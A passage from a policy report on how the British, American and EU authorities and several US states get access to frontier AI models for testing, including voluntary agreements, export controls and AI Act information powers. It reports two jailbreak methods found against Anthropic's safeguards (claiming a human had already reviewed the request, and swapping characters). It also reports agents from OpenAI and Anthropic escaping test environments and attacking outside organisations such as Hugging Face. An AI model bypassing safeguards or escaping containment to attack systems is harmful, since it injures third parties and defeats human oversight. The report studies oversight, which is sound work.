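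eWeek raises a related problem, which is whether the duty should cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. Many of the risks appear only in the second case. A chatbot that can merely answer questions cannot create a false identity and submit code to a stranger's project. But a developer may sell one model for use with thousands of different tools, and AISI could not test every combination before launch.

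The Gemini dispute shows that a law would have to define release to include public "experimental" versions. It would also need a minimum testing period, perhaps with an exception for small updates. Without a minimum period, a developer could comply by handing over the model just before launch, as it could have under the Bletchley pledges.

eWeek suggests that further incidents involving real systems could strengthen the case for a legal duty. The July incident supports that argument only in part, because it happened during the government's own testing. A developer could reasonably object to a law that forced it to hand over a dangerous model, with its safeguards off, to testers who had left the internet connected. AISI has since changed its practice and no longer enables internet access as standard. A legal duty on developers would be easier to defend if it came with security requirements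 for AISI as well.

The earlier problems with access are a stronger argument for legislation than the September dispute. Most developers were slow to provide early access in 2024, and in 2025 Google could apparently wait until after a public launch to provide access. No foreign government is known to have caused either problem. A law with a clear deadline could have addressed both, but its effect on the White House request would have been uncertain.

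Narayan's October proposals did not include such a law. He planned to say in a speech on 12 October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, Butcher reported. But the amendments he was due to announce to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the requirements for operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about attacks on power or water companies, but AISI would not gain a right to test new models before release.

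## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the federal levers behind its agreements

Like its British counterpart, AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no power to demand a model. But by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five American companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI had an advantage over AISI because the companies it tests are American, so other parts of its own government can disrupt their business. The Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026.

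### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration established the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these agreements covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. By the end of the year, the agreements had led to the joint tests with the British institute.

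An order by President Biden had also required AI companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the agreements continued. A statutory duty would have been harder to cancel, since a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

The Trump administration renamed the center later in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). National security has nonetheless become the main subject of the center's published plans. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. The center renegotiated its two agreements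 to match his directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The five companies then taking part did not include Meta, although SecureWorld concluded that every major American developer was participating.

The companies had their own reasons to sign. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic showed that users could bypass the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by replacing some characters with others, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. According to SecureWorld, companies also have a commercial motive, because those that take part help define what counts as safe AI and government testing stimulates demand for AI security products.

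### What the agreements provide

NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, published the most detailed public account of the agreements' terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement describes four kinds of access in general language and omits important details.

| Provision | What it lets testers do | What the announcement omits |
|---|---|---|
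| Access before release | Report a weakness while the developer can still fix it | How many days the testers get |
| Reduced-safeguard versions | Distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that refuses to | Which developers supply them, and for which models |
| Testing in classified settings | Use methods and threat information that officials cannot show to a company | How much of the result the developer learns |
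| Testing after release | Check whether a fix worked and try new attacks | How long special access continues |

NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes do not.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. This lets a small center use expertise it could not afford to hire. It also means a developer that signs with CAISI is in practice showing its model to several parts of the government.

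Some of the evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 were of advanced models that were still unreleased, which their developers may already have been using internally. The total number of evaluations is hard to interpret because one might be a few days of questions about chemistry and another might be weeks of attacks on a simulated network. CAISI may also have evaluated the same model several times, so its total is not comparable with the 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025.

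NIST did not state how many of the evaluations CAISI had published, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement what share of the work remains confidential. The two joint reports with AISI from 2024 are public.

### The executive order and its "covered" models

The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release. The order that Trump signed on 2 June made review voluntary. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the government's review window from the proposed 90 days to 30.

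Under the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies first develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that defend critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

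Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The window also closes before the trusted partners receive the model. They may receive it some time before the public does, so the government could finish its review well before a general launch.

Only cyber capabilities determine whether a model is covered. A model that gave expert help with making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST's director, but does not list the department among those the NSA must consult when deciding which models are covered. CAISI, which has more experience of testing commercial models than any other part of the government, could therefore have little say in that decision.

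*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August officials met representatives of more than ten companies. The White House confirmed that only those companies would learn the details. It had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

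*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one detail of the framework, an exemption for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption spares smaller developers some delay, but it leaves out the models for which early testing might matter most. A company cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, though it can improve the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers.

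The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form". Its section on frontier models must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit, but another section preserves every power that departments already hold under other laws. A developer could decline the review without breaching the order, but departments could still use those powers. The Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

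### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A company that sells access online seldom knows its users' nationality, and Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

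Export controls govern who may receive a technology, but they do not entitle officials to inspect it. The letter therefore gave the government something to bargain with but no new right to see Anthropic's models.

The letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem small, and because the letter gave no details, outsiders could not compare its account with the government's.

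After two weeks of talks, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter of 26 June did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the ban began, the department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review of its security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

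By then Anthropic had updated the safeguards to block the reported technique. It also planned to give the government early access to new models, share information on serious jailbreaks faster and do joint safety research, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. It proposed a standard scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which the industry lacked. Such a scale could have helped in June, when the company and the department disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was.

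Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the update and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the technical fix may have done less to end the ban than the promises that came with it. CAISI's access may also have helped, because the department did not have to rely only on the company's word.

### Agreement or threat?

The sequence of events fits neither description neatly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements almost two years before the export controls, and CAISI had also completed its first 40 evaluations before the controls, so fear of a ban like the one in June cannot explain that access. Part of Anthropic's offer in June was early access to new models, which its agreement with CAISI already covered. The ban may have secured earlier or fuller access, but the public terms are too vague to show how much.

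The pressure had been growing before June. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute was about military use, not testing, but it showed other developers that the administration was willing to punish a company for refusing its demands. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements two months after the designation. They may have signed for the same reasons Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2024, or to avoid similar treatment.

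A simple model helps to explain why both can be true. A developer has reason to accept testing if

benefit of testing + (chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation) > cost of testing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing brings a company 2 units of benefit and 5 units of harm from delay and the risk of leaks. Without a threat, the company will refuse. If refusing carries a 10% chance of a ban that would do 40 units of harm, avoiding that risk adds 4 units to the benefit of testing. The total is now 6, so the company will cooperate, even though nobody has threatened it directly. A company that gets 7 units of benefit from testing would cooperate in either case. An observer would see both companies sign the same voluntary agreement.

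In late June, OpenAI reportedly limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to a few trusted partners whose access officials approved individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of soft compliance. In Ji's view, companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. RUSI drew a similar lesson from the export controls, writing that what companies offer voluntarily "can also be commanded".

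Why a developer agrees to give a tester more access matters, partly because a threat that secures access can support any other request, including ones that reduce oversight. When the White House asked developers in September to hold models back from British testers, it could rely on the same fear of retaliation. A statute that required testing would specify what officials could demand, and a company could ask a court to reject anything more.

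Threats may also discourage candour. Anthropic lost sales of its newest models for 18 days over a jailbreak it considered minor, and another developer that discovers a similar weakness might now hesitate to report it. Threats could instead encourage reporting, because a developer that hides a jailbreak risks a harsher response if officials find it themselves. Anthropic's promise to share such information faster is consistent with this, but it made that promise while trying to get a ban lifted.

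EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Five Democratic senators also wanted a law. Before the August meeting, they wrote to the White House to ask how it judged models and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They argued that companies needed clear rules rather than changing instructions from the administration.

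### The White House accord and the House bill

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Meta signed the accord but had not announced an agreement with CAISI, while Microsoft had an agreement but did not sign.

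Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of checks under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
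3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A company that did all this would know much more about its own models, but the government might learn nothing because the reports go to the board. The external auditor could be a public body such as CAISI, but it could also be a private firm. The accord's main value to an oversight body may come later, if companies keep the records it calls for and a regulator or inspector has a right to see them. When New York's inspector general examined police technology, there were often no such records to ask for.

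The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unless the board's members could see test results or company records, they would be in much the same position as New York's task force.

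Congress has considered making CAISI permanent. The center has no lasting legal status, so an administration can easily reorganise it. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns left after four days as director in 2026. SecureWorld reports that he had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic for the job before White House officials objected to his ties to the company.

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew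 it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

Permanent status would make it harder for a president to abolish the center, and a larger budget would let it test more models. Neither would require developers to hand over their models, though other proposals in Congress would make testing compulsory. In the oversight model that scores access, skill and authority, Obernolte's bill would mostly raise skill. It would improve access only to the extent that companies cooperate more readily with a better tester, as Narayan says they do in Britain.

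### Who learns the results

The American arrangements give officials a lot of information and the public very little. The NSA's threshold is classified, CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, and the framework for covered models is secret. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to examine models rest on a published law.

Secrecy affects both the purpose of the testing and who learns about it. NIST says the agreements are meant partly to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. Officials can pursue that aim without telling a school whether a chatbot is safe for its pupils. They might even see a model's hacking ability as a national asset. And because CAISI concentrates on national security, its evaluations, published or not, may never cover risks such as discrimination or harm to children.

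Supporters of confidential testing can answer that it benefits people who never read the reports. When Anthropic fixed the weaknesses that CAISI found in its safeguards, every user got a safer model. Publishing CAISI's method before the fix would have helped attackers. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A rural hospital needs those repairs more than a description of the model that found the flaws. Companies might also refuse to share unreleased models if they expected details to appear in the press.

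This justifies withholding some details for a time, but not keeping the criteria secret or declining to say how many evaluations CAISI has published. British practice also casts doubt on the claim that companies would stop cooperating. AISI published an unflattering account of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and OpenAI still gave AISI special access to the next model. CAISI could at least name the models it tested, say when it tested them and report whether the developers fixed the serious problems. Members of Congress could then ask why a company released a model with a known weakness.

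The Commerce Department's inspector general, who is entitled to the department's records, could also examine whether CAISI's findings influenced the export controls on Anthropic. The inspector general could then tell Congress whether officials had acted on technical evidence, even if that evidence had to remain classified.

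## Legal powers to demand information from frontier developers

The British and American testing agreements leave developers legally free to refuse, but in the European Union a developer that refuses risks a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and model access from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. By early December it had sent many requests for information but had apparently not demanded access to any model. American officials have narrower legal powers, which mostly concern consumer protection and the reporting of incidents.

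### From documents to the model

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It usually starts by requesting documents. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act already requires developers to keep, as well as any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

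The Act requires developers to write much of this documentation, so the AI Office is less likely than New York's inspector general to find that a record never existed, though the records may still contain little detail.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. For these investigations, it does not have to request documents first. In both cases the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states before the evaluation.

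Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Before an evaluation, for example, it can ask about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue is optional for the Office, so a developer cannot delay a formal request by insisting on one.

None of this requires developers to submit every new model for testing before launch. The Commission has to choose a model, give its reasons and set a deadline. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, Article 92 does not mention release, and lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers unreleased models. The Act therefore does not clearly contradict Narayan, who knew of no country outside the United States that gets pre-release access by law.

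### What counts as access to a model

Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software send inputs to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission ask for much more. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, this can include the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it is working. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Few outside testers get anything close to this white-box access by agreement.

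The regulation also addresses ways a company could obstruct a test while technically complying. For instance, the Commission can set minimum speeds for the interface. If testers had 50,000 questions and the interface answered one every ten seconds, they would need almost six days to run the set once. The developer must also ensure that no technical constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. The Commission could use that clause to demand a version of the model with reduced safeguards, but a developer might dispute this because the regulation does not explicitly mention such versions.

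The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. A company that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them or work out what the regulator suspects.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. When the Commission checks their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Checking for contracts is awkward because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers, but the Commission does not have to reject everyone who has had one. The developer can object to an expert, and experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security.

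In April, the trade association CCIA Europe (2026) told the Commission that its draft of these rules needed "significant improvements". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the final regulation entered into force on 10 August. This was eight days after the enforcement powers began.

### Orders, fines and secrecy

Once the European Commission has the information, *Article 93* lets it request that a developer take steps to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping documentation, or take measures to reduce a risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

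The second kind is available only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so the AI Office must have examined the model first. If the office had only exchanged letters with developers, it could fine them for breaking the rules but could not use this clause to make them fix a dangerous model. A developer can also offer its own commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

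In an emergency, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power.

Article 101 covers fines. A developer can be liable for breaking the Act's substantive rules, but also for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. The limit is

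maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover

The two amounts are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For one with €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A developer therefore cannot avoid a fine simply by answering slowly, though the public may wait a long time for a result.

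The Commission generally may not disclose developers' business secrets that it obtains in proceedings. But it can require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document, and to supply a redacted copy with a description of what it removed. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. New York's task force had no comparable way to respond to the broad proprietary claims that the AI Now Institute complained about.

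### The first requests

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission described these as its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue them, using formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing those risks.

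Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the European Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview with Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and what they did with safety recommendations from outside the company. It also asked how they monitored the use of a model after release.

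Press accounts differ on which companies received which questions. Euractiv reported that some developers of the most advanced models got the safety questions, while more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training, and mentions no such division. Mätzler's account suggests that the Commission sent a general set of questions widely and added others for the most capable models, which may explain the difference. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

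The question about outside evaluators is an unusual use of a compulsory power. Developers decide by private agreement how deeply AISI, CAISI or a non-profit can test their models, and the public rarely learns the terms. A full set of answers would let the Commission compare the access different companies give evaluators.

A company must answer a formal request from the Commission. If it doesn't, Euractiv reports, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to reply. These powers also apply to companies that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Meta, for example, had not signed it by the end of July, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

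### OpenAI, Anthropic and the agents that got out

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. These breaches were separate from the incident in AISI's tests that month.

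Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Both companies had replied by early December.

This is some of the best evidence so far in favor of giving regulators a legal right to information. The same two companies had already handed over what they were willing to give, and the regulator needed more. But outsiders cannot tell how much the formal replies added. The AI Office may also have set a high standard for the voluntary documents because it was preparing a possible case. AISI might have found the same documents adequate for improving its tests.

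There is also evidence from Europe for the opposite view. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act and cannot fine Anthropic under it, so the offer fits RUSI's finding that developers hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. However, Anthropic may have wanted a cybersecurity agency to see the model because it was good at hacking.

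On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not used its power to demand access to either company's models, and there is no public sign that it has used this power on any other company's models.

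An investigator may not need access to the model to find out why an agent escaped, and would start with the logs, the design of the test environment and the warnings that staff received. Access would help the investigator find out whether the model would do the same thing again. AISI answered a question of that kind about GPT-6 Astra by running the model in a simulated environment. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. An alert from the panel is one way an evaluation can start.

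The first four months provide little evidence of whether the EU can use its powers to reach a finding in time to affect a launch. The Commission took three weeks to send its first requests and was still reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in December, by which time both companies had released newer models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has political reasons to be cautious. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

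### Does the Act reach testing and internal use?

Both breaches happened during tests, which the Act may not cover. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raise the question of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment. The disagreement is over two exemptions.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and deploys "for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Lawyers who give these clauses a broad reading argue that the summer's breaches fall outside the Commission's reach. Virkkunen says the Act is adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking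 told Bloomberg that the breaches might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

A related question is whether the Act covers internal deployment. Developers may use a model themselves for months before they release it, and they may never release some models. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. If the Act did not apply to models used only internally, the AI Office might have no right to ask about the most capable models in existence.

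In a memorandum for Apollo Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, Pistillo says it is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers a developer's internal use of its systems, but he finds several arguments that it does. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which is defined to include supplying the system "for own use". It also applies to organisations in the EU that use a system, which could cover a foreign developer's European staff. And it can apply when a system runs elsewhere but people in the EU use its output.

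Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the exempt period in Article 2(8) ends with the first deployment of any kind, including deployment inside the company. On the Article 2(6) exemption, it relies on the word "sole". A model that helps to develop a company's next product serves a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one, and the Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The memorandum also borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which associates scientific research with controlled conditions and laboratory scale. Apollo's reading would draw the line as follows:

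| What the developer is doing | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training or testing a model that nobody has deployed | No | Article 2(8) excludes work before deployment |
| Letting staff use a model, built into an internal tool, to develop products | Yes | Internal use is deployment, and the research is not purely scientific |
| Running a model made only to simulate how a fruit fly moves | No | Article 2(6) excludes purely scientific research |

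The second row is the contentious one. For general-purpose models, as opposed to the systems built from them, the Act refers only to "placing on the market", not to putting into service. A developer could therefore argue that a model used only by its own staff has not been placed on the market. Apollo replies that staff normally use a model as part of a larger system, with tools and permissions, and that Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. Recitals are explanatory passages that guide courts but create no duties themselves.

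Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption counts against the Commission, but it does not cover models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Frontier models are the most likely to fall into that category, so on balance the passage probably helps the Commission.

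Geography is a harder problem for the Commission. Most of Apollo's arguments depend on some connection to the EU, such as European staff or output used there. A company that ran an unreleased model only in California, for its American staff, and kept the results there could argue that it had no such connection.

Apollo's reading helps the Commission less with the summer's breaches than with internal deployment, because it still exempts testing before any deployment. Article 2(8) covers only the time before release, so it would not exempt a test in which the agent ran on a model already on sale. If the model was unreleased and the company was only testing it, the Commission would need a different argument.

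Pistillo mentions one way the European Commission could learn about developers' internal use of AI models. For models that the EU AI Act covers, Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice applies this requirement to a model's whole life, including its development. Once a developer releases a model, the Commission may therefore be able to examine how the company tested it before release. Signatories of the code must also describe in their reports how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Commission could learn a good deal about internal use from these requirements, but only for models that eventually reach the market.

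OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report. A cautious company might notify a regulator to be safe, so the notification does not concede that the Act applies. But the dispute over whether it applies has not yet stopped information from reaching the Commission, and the companies have also answered the Commission's questions. They may wait to argue the point until they face a fine, when a court could decide it.

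They may also have a defence based on timing, because the Hugging Face breach happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. That defence would not apply to a misleading answer to a request sent in October.

### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can demand information from almost any company. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

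Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

The FTC is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Suppose a company advertised a safeguard as reliable after its engineers had reported that it often failed. The FTC could compare the advertisement with the engineers' messages and then question under oath the executives who had read them. Testing the model would not reveal what the executives knew. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents, answers and access to the model, but they do not mention questioning staff under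 oath.

The consumer protection approach works best when a company has misled or harmed its customers, so it is poorly suited to a model that only the company's own staff use. It also normally begins after something has gone wrong. The reported demands were for documents and testimony, which would not by themselves show what a new model can do.

The FTC can subpoena a developer whether or not the developer cooperates with CAISI's testers. The June executive order had expressly preserved powers of this kind. If the FTC learned of a problem because a company had told CAISI about it in confidence, other companies might share less with CAISI, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

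### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large frontier developers to report to the state or the public even when they are not under investigation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | What the developer must disclose | When |
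|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework and critical safety incidents | Incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar information, plus an annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and manages severe risks. It lets officials and the public compare what a company did with what it promised. But the developer writes the framework, and a vague one would be as hard to audit against as the New York police's surveillance policies.

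California's law is clearer than the AI Act about internal deployment. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. As enacted in 2025, it also requires them to send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state therefore learns about models that are not on sale, but it receives the company's own summary and has no general right under the law to repeat the tests.

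A reporting deadline of 15 days or 72 hours matters only once the company has decided that an event fits the definition of an incident. Under SB 53 as enacted, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke into another company's network and hurt nobody might not qualify on that ground. But the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so an escape could still be reportable.

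SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a company's practices do not match its framework can tell the authorities, which gives the state a source of information that the company's own reports cannot replace. Mätzler notes that the European AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The Illinois audits could provide the most detailed information of the three, because an independent auditor may be able to see internal records that a developer would never publish. How much the state learns will depend on what the auditor must report and whether the developer can choose a lenient auditor. Nobody will have completed an audit under the law before 2028.

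The penalties are small compared with the EU's. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The RAISE Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is at most 0.005%. A developer that did not want to disclose something might treat the fine as a minor cost, though it would also have to consider the publicity.

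### Bills in Congress

No federal law yet requires developers to let the government test their models. The most direct attempt is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, and companies that broke the rules would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

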